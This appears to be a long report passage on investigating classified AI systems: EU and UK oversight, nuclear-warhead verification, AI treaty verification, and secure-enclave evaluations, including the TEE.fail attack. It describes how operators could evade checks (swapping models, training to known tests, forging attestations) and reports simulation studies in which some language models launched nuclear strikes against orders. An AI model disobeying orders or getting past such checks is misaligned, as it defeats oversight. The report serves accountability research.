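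Suppose a border guard relies on this version and shoots a traveller. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A separate provision puts a similar duty on the authority using the system. Six months may be too short for a family that must learn that an AI system was involved before it can ask for the logs. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a late investigation might have the design documents but no logs from the time of the shooting.

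Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths that a system causes directly or indirectly. The provider must report a death to the national supervisory authority as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link, and no later than ten days after learning of the incident. The usual limit for other serious incidents is 15 days. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause until it has informed the authority. This addresses the worry that a developer might update a model before anyone can examine it, but only briefly, so an inspector who wanted the original weights would have to ask for a sealed copy straight away.

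Article 78(3) is the Act's closest equivalent to the American system of cleared investigators. When a police, immigration or asylum authority develops its own high-risk system in certain fields, such as biometrics, law enforcement or migration, the technical documentation stays on its premises. The supervisory authority can demand immediate access to the documentation or a copy of it, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read it. The documentation covers matters such as the system's design, training data and testing, but it is not the model itself and would not show what happened in a particular incident.

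Under other articles of the AI Act, supervisors can also obtain the training and test data, and they can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the external regulator as the typical black-box investigator and note that providers have no standard way to disclose their evidence. The Act could bring a regulator much closer to white-box access. A significant gap remains because police who report an incident with a system they use need not include sensitive operational data, which in the border case might be the prompt or the camera feed.

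These duties are not yet fully in force for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment effective from 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include policing and migration, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Articles 12 and 19 are among the postponed rules. Article 73 has an earlier starting date, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

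### Permanent inspection of British intelligence

An accident board has a crash to investigate, but a family may never find out that an intelligence agency's software harmed them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the agencies without waiting for a complaint. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the post to oversee how public authorities use surveillance powers, including bulk data collection. If the model that flagged the pharmacist used phone records collected in bulk, the Commissioner could examine how officials had obtained and used them. The Commissioner does not oversee military targeting in general, so this oversight would not help the electrician's family.

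The Commissioner must be a current or former senior judge. Officials must provide any documents and information the Commissioner requires, and access to their computer systems. A special advocate has less access, and mostly works from the files the government has served. A Commissioner who suspected that the pharmacist's file was incomplete could send an inspector to look at the database.

Judges are rarely software experts, so the Act provides for a Technology Advisory Panel. The Commissioner appoints its members, who advise on how changing technology affects surveillance and how surveillance can intrude less on privacy. Its scientists could help the Commissioner ask why the model had flagged a bank card, or whether officials had measured the model's errors. But the panel's statutory role is advisory and doesn't include reconstructing individual decisions.

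Inspectors with permanent access can still miss problems. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully kept personal data for years without applying the required safeguards. The failures went back to 2014, but MI5 did not report them to the Commissioner until 2019, even though inspectors for the Commissioner and the Commissioner's predecessors had visited throughout that period. Inspectors of AI systems would face the same difficulty if an agency did not disclose a model. A complete register of models, which inspectors could compare with purchasing records and computer use, would make such an omission harder.

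The person affected may also hear nothing. The Commissioner must tell someone about a serious error that caused them significant harm, but only if doing so is in the public interest, and national security is a factor in that decision. The Commissioner could discover that the pharmacist lost her passport because of a faulty rating and still decide not to tell her.

### Independence from whom?

The *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2019), by Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons, offer a common standard for judging these bodies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy, a research and teaching institute, published them. The guidelines are not binding and concern the law of war, but their tests also apply well to investigations of aircraft accidents and surveillance.

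Under the guidelines, an effective investigation is one that can establish whether a violation took place, identify the individual and systemic causes, and prepare the way for any remedy. It must be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt. Military investigators can count as independent if they are outside the chain of command of the people under investigation and free from its influence. The guidelines also stress recording military operations and preserving evidence at the scene, which for an AI system would include the prompt and the logs. They call for openness but allow states to limit what they publish for security reasons.

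| Investigator | Who appoints | Who controls access to secrets | Technical skill | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force accident board | The commander of a major command | The military | Aviation, maintenance and medical officers, with added experts | The same command, with Air Force headquarters involved in serious cases |
| NTSB | The US president appoints its five members | The military sets the level needed for its material | Its own engineers, with help from manufacturers | The NTSB, except for classified information |
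| AI Act supervisor | The member state | The member state | The Act requires staff who understand AI | The supervisor, within the Act's confidentiality rules |
| UK Commissioner | The prime minister, on a recommendation from senior judges and the Lord Chancellor | The government vets the staff | Inspectors and the advisory panel | The prime minister, after consulting the Commissioner |

Air Force accident boards meet part of the standard. The board's president must come from outside the wing that had the accident, and must be a general if anyone died. The president alone forms the opinion on the cause, and the commander who approves the report confirms only that it follows the rules. These safeguards may be enough if a pilot or mechanic made the mistake, but they are weaker if the mistake was a decision to put a poorly tested model into service, since the commander who appoints the board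 may have made that decision. The public report is also not allowed to recommend changes. Recommendations go into the privileged safety report, so a family may learn the cause of a crash but not how the Air Force plans to prevent another.

The NTSB and the British Commissioner are more independent of the people they investigate. The AI Act's supervisors for policing and migration should be too, because member states must choose data protection authorities or bodies with similar guarantees of independence. The British government needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament to remove the Commissioner, except in a few cases, such as when the Commissioner is sentenced to prison. But the government also provides the Commissioner's staff and budget, and could use this to weaken the office.

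In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that an outside employment board could not review the merits of a refusal. An agency under investigation might therefore be able to remove a troublesome expert by questioning his reliability. It could also leave his clearance in place but decide that he has no need to know about the model. A different agency should decide both clearance and need to know, and should have to give its reasons to the head of the investigation.

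Even a well-protected investigator may be unable to correct a false public statement. Suppose a minister calls the model behind the pharmacist's rating highly accurate, and a cleared inspector then finds that it was wrong about most of the people it flagged. The inspector cannot publish that finding if it is secret. The British prime minister can remove passages from the Commissioner's annual report on national security grounds, but must tell Parliament whether anything is missing. The pharmacist's lawyers would then know that the report had a gap, but not that it concerned her.

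## Verifying nuclear warheads without seeing inside them

A government can clear its own inspectors to read its secrets, but it will not clear a rival state's. If two rivals agree to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads each, an inspector from one side has to confirm that the sealed drums in the other's store contain real warheads, without learning how the warheads work. Even an inspector from a friendly state would face limits, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire the weapons.

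US and Russian treaties could limit deployed weapons by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide. Warheads in storage have no launcher to count, so since the 1990s physicists have worked on tests that settle one agreed question about a secret object without revealing anything else. An inquiry into a classified AI model could use such a test to help establish the model's identity.

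### Attributes and templates

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, distinguishes two kinds of test. In an attribute check, the two sides agree on a few unclassified properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and a machine reports whether the object has them. In a template check, a machine records a detailed radiation "fingerprint" of the object and compares it with that of a reference item the inspector already accepts as genuine.

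An attribute check is easier to agree on than a template check, but it is also easier to cheat. The host (the state under inspection) knows in advance which frauds will pass. If the agreed minimum were two kilograms of plutonium, the host could put a plain lump of slightly more than that in the drum and keep the warhead. A template check makes this much harder, because a substitute has to match the real warhead in detail. But the fingerprint is secret, and somebody first has to establish that the reference item is a real warhead.

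### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from weapons programmes. Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants considered four levels of ambition and chose the second, under which the IAEA would accept secret objects for monitoring but would not try to prove that they were warheads or parts of warheads. They first looked for a measurement that could not reveal secrets and found none. They then turned to an information barrier, which measures the secret object without restriction but shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

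*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a machine that would check three attributes: whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. The machine would combine a neutron counter with a gamma-ray detector, because calculating the mass required both. The computers had no hard drives. Their programs were stored on chips that nobody could rewrite, and the measurements stayed in memory that lost its contents when the power went off. If anyone opened the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate "watchdog" device would cut the power.

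The inspector also needed a reason to trust the green light. The machine therefore had an open mode, in which the inspector could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode it was in, so a dishonest host could not simply program it to give correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode. This protection was incomplete because the unclassified samples might differ greatly from the secret items, and a rigged program could in principle have recognised a secret item from its radiation.

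An information barrier can hide equipment faults as well as secrets. Both prototypes the US team built had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could see no diagnostic information. They spent a lot of time looking for the causes. An investigator who receives only a yes-or-no answer about an AI model would have the same difficulty telling whether the model was wrong or the machine was broken.

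The three parties' working group reported in 2002 finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the verification. But the governments ended the project without putting it into use. Shea attributes this to weaker support from the Bush and Putin administrations and to a separate plutonium agreement that had drawn political attention away.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, later tested a similar barrier in an exercise. They swapped roles to avoid risking real secrets. Norway played "Torland", the owner of ten "Odin" bombs, and British inspectors from "Luvania" came to watch it dismantle one. The bomb was a mock-up in which radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011), a presentation by the chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, describes the equipment and the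 lessons. The teams built two prototypes from one agreed design, one in each country, using cheap commercial parts. Each prototype showed a green light if the material was present and a red light if it was not.

The hosts searched the inspectors with metal detectors, made them change clothes and gave them numbered notepads. The inspectors sealed containers and tracked the mock bomb from room to room. Høibråten concluded that once the technology was good enough, inspectors could follow a warhead through its dismantlement with high confidence. But they could not confirm that the object Torland had presented on the first day was a real Odin bomb. He called this the "initialisation problem", and it remained unsolved. He also warned that a barrier is "only as good as the level of trust placed in it".

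### Who builds the machine

Each side has reason to distrust a machine the other built. An inspector may suspect that a hidden switch fakes a passing result, while the host may suspect that a hidden transmitter sends the measurements abroad. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the host's check for leaks certification and the inspector's check for honest results authentication. In ordinary IAEA inspections, the inspectors design the equipment and the host then certifies it. With secret warheads, the host has tended to build the equipment and give the inspectors very limited access. Both sides want to be the last to examine the machine before it measures anything.

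MacArthur and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory propose that the two sides design the machine together. The host would then certify several identical copies. The inspector would choose one at random for the inspection and take at least one other home to dismantle.

Suppose there are ten copies and dismantling always reveals tampering. A host that rigged all ten would certainly be caught. The host would have the best chance of cheating undetected if it rigged five, because the inspector would use a rigged copy and take home an honest one about 28% of the time. If the inspector took three copies home, the host's best chance would fall to about 13%. The method fails if the tampering is too subtle for the inspector's laboratory to find, and the Los Alamos authors concede that nobody yet understands the practicalities well.

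In a later proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, use a processor design from the 1970s, partly because such old electronics should be easier to trust. They also report that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier. The United States had once certified one for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no means of checking it.

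### A test that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography to avoid measuring the secret at all. They published the method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

A beam of neutrons shines through the warhead onto a row of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a rough X-ray-like picture, which the inspector must not see. Before the inspection, the host therefore secretly starts each detector's count at the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would block there. This example has three detectors, and each would count 20 neutrons with nothing in the way.

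| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 8 | 15 | 11 |
| Neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Reading for the genuine warhead | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Neutrons that pass through a fake | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Reading for the fake | 20 | 24 | 20 |

The inspector sees only the final readings. For a genuine warhead these are all 20, a number both sides agreed on in advance, so the inspector learns nothing from them about its design. The fake has too little material in front of the second detector, which reads 24.

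A dishonest host could prepare a special set of detectors for the fake, starting at 8, 11 and 11, so that the fake also reads 20, 20 and 20. But the host must present two sets of detectors, one for the reference warhead and one for the item under test, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes with which object. If the special set ends up behind the reference warhead, that warhead reads 20, 16 and 20, while the fake reads 20, 24 and 20. The fraud therefore has a one-in-two chance of succeeding. With fresh detectors and a new random choice each time, a cheat would have a one-in-32 chance of passing five rounds. This is consistent with the 95% confidence that Glaser (2015) gives for five rounds in slides for a talk at Los Alamos.

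Real neutron counts vary by chance, and this variation must not reveal the secret either. If the host loaded the second detector with exactly 15 neutrons every time, only the warhead's count, which averages five, would vary. An inspector who repeated the test often enough could work out the five from the spread of the readings. The host therefore has to load the detectors with real neutrons, so that the starting count varies too. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The sum of two independent Poisson counts averaging 15 and 5 is also a Poisson count, with an average and variance of 20. Any other split of the 20 gives the same spread, so the spread does not reveal the warhead's share.

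### The laboratory demonstration

The 2014 results came from computer calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the central idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The detectors were seven glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A neutron that hit a droplet could turn it into a visible bubble. The tubes had no electronics that either side could tamper with, and they kept their bubbles between exposures, so the host could load them with bubbles beforehand.

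The team arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood in place of a warhead. They loaded the tubes to complement this pattern, then tested that pattern and four altered ones. After ten exposures of each pattern, the expected total was 1,191 bubbles per tube.

| Object under the hood | Probability that a genuine item would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same pattern | 47% |
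| Pattern reversed left to right | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The genuine pattern passed easily, and the readings did not reveal its shape. Three of the fakes were obvious. The fourth was borderline, since an inspector who rejected items only below 1% would have accepted it. The team recommended a stricter test or more repetitions to detect changes that small.

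The experiment supports the physics, but it used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. The team played both host and inspector, so the experiment did not test whether two rival states could carry out the procedure. Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often a host could cheat undetected in a larger inspection of ten items, one of them the reference. If a badly matched fake has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a host using the best strategy they considered would escape detection up to 19% of the time in a single round. They thought the risk of being caught might be enough to deter cheating, and further rounds would lower the host's chance of escaping detection.

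The method still requires a reference warhead that the inspector trusts. The proposed solution is to let the inspector choose one from a deployed missile. A state is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on for its defence, so this approach solves much of Høibråten's initialisation problem.

### From a warhead to a set of weights

A template check could also be used on the classified model that recommended firing on the electrician's van. It would have four steps:

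1. **The reference item.** On the day of installation, the ministry copies the model's weights onto a disk. The ministry and a court official both seal it, and the ministry publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. **The item under test.** After the shooting, an inspector chooses one of the checkpoint computers without warning, and technicians extract the weights from it.
3. **The comparison.** A machine that both sides have examined computes a hash of each file and compares them.
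4. **The answer.** A green light means that the hashes match and a red light means that they do not. The inspector never sees a weight.

Warhead researchers already use part of this method. A 2020 system by Glaser and colleagues reduces a warhead's fingerprint to 12 secret numbers and stores them on a punched card, along with arbitrary padding that stops anyone from guessing the contents. At every inspection the machine displays the card's hash, so the inspector would notice if the host had swapped the card. In tests, a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium passed the comparison all 100 times.

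Comparing weights is easier than comparing warheads in one respect, because two copies of a file are either identical or not, and a single comparison shows which without secret starting counts. Inspectors comparing warheads have to agree on a tolerance, since genuine warheads differ slightly and radiation counts vary. However, even harmless changes to the weights change their hash. If engineers had converted the weights to a more compact number format so that the model ran faster on the checkpoint's computers, the light would be red even if the model behaved almost identically. The ministry would need to seal the converted version too.

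The comparison has more serious limits when investigators use it to reconstruct the shooting. A state that hands over a warhead for dismantlement no longer has it, but a ministry can make unlimited perfect copies of a file. It could keep an approved model ready for inspectors and run a different one at the checkpoint. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing the computer without warning, but they would still check only the model installed on the day of the inspection. If staff had run a different model during the shooting and restored the approved one afterwards, the light would still be green.

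The initialisation problem also arises here, because the ministry might have sealed the wrong model, by mistake or on purpose. An inspector could reduce this risk by taking the reference copy from a randomly chosen computer in operation, much as a warhead inspector might choose a deployed missile. An investigator would need further evidence, such as a signed statement from a secure enclave or a digital zero-knowledge proof, to show that the sealed weights produced a particular output.

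Even a perfect match doesn't explain why the model rated the van as an attack, and the fault might be in the prompt or the settings instead of the weights. This hardly matters for a warhead, because the inspector only needs to know that it is genuine.

An inquiry would learn more about the model's behaviour from an attribute check. The two sides could agree on a pass mark, and a barrier could report only whether the model reached it on a set of test vehicles. But the ministry would then know which faults would pass, just as a host knows what would pass a plutonium threshold. If its engineers also knew the test vehicles, they could train the model to do well on those and leave it unreliable on others. The inquiry should therefore choose the vehicles itself, as the defence would in the contractor's trial, and should do so only after the ministry has committed to the weights.

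### Proposals for agreements on AI

Several researchers have used nuclear verification as a guide for possible treaties on AI. The most detailed proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and its collaborators. It divides the task into four questions. Did a state do the computing work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did its known data centres do any undeclared work? Does it have hidden data centres?

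Each of six proposed layers of evidence could in principle answer all four questions. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The layers would be largely independent, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

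The recording devices raise the same dispute as information barriers, and Baker and colleagues propose a similar solution, in which all parties use one simple, open design. The inspected state would scan the devices and take apart a random sample to look for hidden additions, while the inspecting side would check a random sample of the enclosures for tampering. For the analysis, they suggest a small computing centre guarded by both sides. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, and the inspected state would control what left the building, so the centre could analyse a lot of secret data but release only a short answer. An inquiry into a classified model could run its own tests in a centre like this, if the government agreed to build one.

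Most of this technology does not yet exist or has not faced a determined attacker. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial research progress, states could get around the technical layers. They doubt that current chips' security features are strong enough, and they estimate that replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

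Research on the sensors has continued. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to examine whether the current a chip draws can be used to check its owner's account of what it is doing. Such readings could help catch a state that trained a forbidden model while claiming to answer routine requests. They would be far less useful for determining what a model had concluded about one van.

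The RAND scheme covers only work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. This keeps inspectors out of small businesses and private computers, but it could also exclude many weapons. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A model that only rates vehicles at a checkpoint might never need enough computing to be covered. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features and data recorders might eventually cover small uses of very large models. This would be more relevant to a system such as Maven if it relied on such a model.

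In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, contrast military AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement can show whether a military model will make a catastrophic decision.

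They support this with experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study escalated conflicts, and in a later study of twelve models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and o1, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would do this. But the main argument does not depend on these rates. A hash can show that two states are discussing the same model, but not that the model is safe.

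Fujimoto and Benz propose that states agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share for inspection, and that they monitor the computing power used for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. But if small models are enough for many military tasks, an army could make a system much more dangerous by connecting it to more weapons, without using more computing power. Fujimoto and Benz also recognise the political obstacles. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, and decades of negotiation have not produced a way to verify the ban on biological weapons.

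### Checking compliance and reconstructing one incident

A treaty inspector wants to know whether a state is following a rule in general, and can accept small errors. The Trilateral Initiative's negotiators assumed that cheating would become strategically important at around 1% of the monitored material, and planned their samples accordingly. Baker and colleagues likewise rely on random samples to check that a state's computers did the declared work. If inspectors saved and reran one in every hundred outputs, they would soon notice a state that routinely used a forbidden model, but there would be a 99% chance that the recommendation about the van was not in the sample.

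| Guarantee | What a treaty inspector asks | What an inquiry into the shooting asks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Do randomly chosen computers hold the declared model? | Did that model produce the recommendation that night? |
| Integrity | Do the sampled records match their hashes? | Is the record of this one request unaltered? |
| Completeness | Does the declared work account for nearly all the computing power? | Is an earlier rating of the van or a second warning missing? |
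| Reproduction | Do sampled outputs come out the same again? | Does this request produce the same recommendation? |
| Explanation | Usually nothing, unless the rule concerns behaviour | Why did the model recommend firing, and did this cause the death? |

Some of the treaty technology could still help an inquiry. Baker and colleagues describe certificates in which a chip signs a statement that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. If the checkpoint's computer had issued one for every request, the inquiry could link the recommendation to the sealed weights. Limited versions of these certificates already exist, but a hostile government could still evade them.

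They also explain why the same model can give different answers to the same request, even when engineers have saved the random seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. Some models are divided into specialised parts and process many requests together in a batch. If one part is busy, the software may send a request to another, so the answer about the van could depend on what other checkpoints asked at the same moment. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove these differences by fixing the arithmetic and saving whole batches. The engineers would have to do this before the shooting, and the ministry would need to keep the other checkpoints' requests too for an exact replay.

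The needs of treaties and inquiries conflict most directly over how long to store data. To protect classified prompts, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them only briefly, perhaps for days, if inspectors find no discrepancy. That is reasonable for a treaty, but an inquiry may not begin for months. Storage is affordable, since they estimate its cost at about 0.01% of the cost of running the model, or less. The ministry could keep its prompts encrypted on its own premises and delete most of them on schedule, but it should have to preserve everything from the hours around any death.

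Such records could also matter between states. Fujimoto and Benz warn that if a military AI system caused an accident that another country took for an attack, the system's owner might be unable to convincingly explain what happened or promise that it would not happen again. A certificate and a replay in a jointly guarded computing centre would let the owner show that its software had recommended the strike. The other country could still suspect that officers had chosen the settings to get that answer, or had wanted to attack anyway.

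## Testing secret models inside secure enclaves

The jointly guarded computing centre that Baker and colleagues propose would let inspectors test a secret model, but two governments would first have to build and staff it. A secure enclave can do a similar job on servers that cloud companies already rent out. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. An inquiry into the van shooting could use one to run its own tests on the ministry's model without seeing the weights or showing the ministry its questions. But the method depends on who physically controls the machine, and in a classified programme that is normally the ministry.

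### How an outsider can tell what a machine is running

The operator of an ordinary computer can read everything the computer processes, and can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both.

To keep the data secret, the chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An operator who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

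To stop the operator from swapping the program, the manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. As the enclave starts, the machine hashes each layer of software before handing control to it, and the chip signs the hashes to produce a statement called an attestation. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software she agreed to. She also supplies a random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so the operator cannot send her an old one.

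The hashes are useful only if she knows what software they stand for. Ideally, anyone can compile the published source code and get the same file, and therefore the same hash. Otherwise she learns only that some fixed program is running, not what it does. The chip's lowest-level software is secret, so only the manufacturer can check it this way. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore claim only that cheating would require the operator and the manufacturer to collude.

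### How two parties run a test

Protecting two customers from each other requires more than protecting one customer from a cloud company. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything else. Each checks the attestation before sending a balance.

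A test of a secret AI model works in much the same way:

1. **Agree the code.** Each side writes its part using a mock version of the other's secret file, with the same format but invented contents. Both sides approve the whole program, including what it will release and to whom.
2. **Check the attestation.** Each side confirms for itself that the enclave is running the agreed software.
3. **Load the secrets.** The owner sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted test data. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
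4. **Run and release.** The program runs the test, sends out the agreed result and deletes the rest.

The party that launches the enclave can switch it off, but has no other special power over it.

The first step is harder when the code is also secret, since a company may not want to reveal how its model works. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for such tests, has a partial solution. A party may black out sections of its code if a checking program confirms that those sections use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

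Testers, like model owners, need secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without mutual privacy, outsiders may struggle to trust an evaluator's independence or results. Sometimes the test questions are themselves state secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a conference on AI assurance, mentions that confidential audits could be used when test data is classified.

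### From a toy model to a commercial one

OpenMined tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip.

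The procedure hid the weights from the institute and the dataset from Anthropic, but let both read all the evaluation code. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the program and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that.

The pilot put no real secrets at risk, so it did not test whether either organisation would trust an enclave with one. It also left the model's architecture visible and used a model small enough to run on one graphics chip. In a cluster of chips, the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model.

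On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, tested the model with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither tester could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

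This is much better evidence than the 2024 pilot because both sides had something to protect. But the technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues gives no scores, and it lists several weaknesses. Google's engineers could not easily rewrite all the model's code using open components, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not independently rebuild some of the system software. Google's own service checked and signed the attestation.

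Google therefore owned the model, ran the data centre and vouched for the enclave. AVERI could reasonably accept this, since Google had invited the test and would have risked its reputation by cheating. A ministry under investigation for a death has a stronger motive to cheat.

### A signed record for each answer

The tests described so far produce an overall result for a model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), at the University of Cambridge, designed a system called *Attestable Audits* that can also document individual answers. It has three stages.

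In the first stage, which is optional, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and smaller versions. If a ministry had converted its model to a more compact format, it could use this statement to prove where the new file came from when inspectors compared weights. In the second stage, an enclave runs the agreed test and publishes a signed record that links the result to the hashes of the model, test code and test data. In the third, someone uses the model inside an enclave and receives with each answer a signed record linking the model, the question, the answer and the earlier test result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident.

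Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated the tests on ordinary machines.

| | Enclave | Similar processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
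| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave hardly affected the scores. The graphics chip did better on knowledge questions mainly because it ran the uncompressed model. A third machine, which ran the compressed model on more processor cores without an enclave, scored 48.6%. The compressed model's three scores differ by up to four percentage points, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how it chooses words. An inquiry should not give much weight to a difference of that size.

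Cost was a bigger problem. Based on the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary processor.

Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight graphics chips, and the testers could examine its internal activity as well as its answers. Enclave protection slowed this white-box work by about 33%, compared with about 7% for ordinary use. Most of the extra delay occurred because the inspection tool made the processor and graphics chips exchange many more messages, all of which the enclave had to encrypt. McCann-Sayles and Verma published the results on the blog of Tinfoil, the company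 whose enclaves Pour Demain used, so they had an interest in a good outcome. Still, a 33% slowdown would hardly matter to an inquiry that has months to work.

### Attackers with physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", another name for an enclave. The attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory and observe the encrypted traffic. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and fairly simple.

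SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could recover secret keys, including some that sign attestations. An attacker with one of these signing keys can forge an attestation for software that is not running in an enclave. The attack also undermines Nvidia's protection for graphics chips, so someone could run an AI model unprotected while a customer believed it was inside an enclave.

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside what its enclaves are meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same view and said the company planned no fix. That position is defensible for the companies' usual customers, who rent machines in guarded data centres from cloud firms that would lose business if they stole from their clients. But an attestation does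 not show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at a blockchain company, points out that a server in an attacker's garage can produce the same attestation as one in a guarded building.

Schnabl and colleagues say that memory encryption protects the Cambridge prototype from physical attackers. But according to the post, Amazon's enclaves do not encrypt memory and offer no protection against an Amazon insider with access to the hardware.

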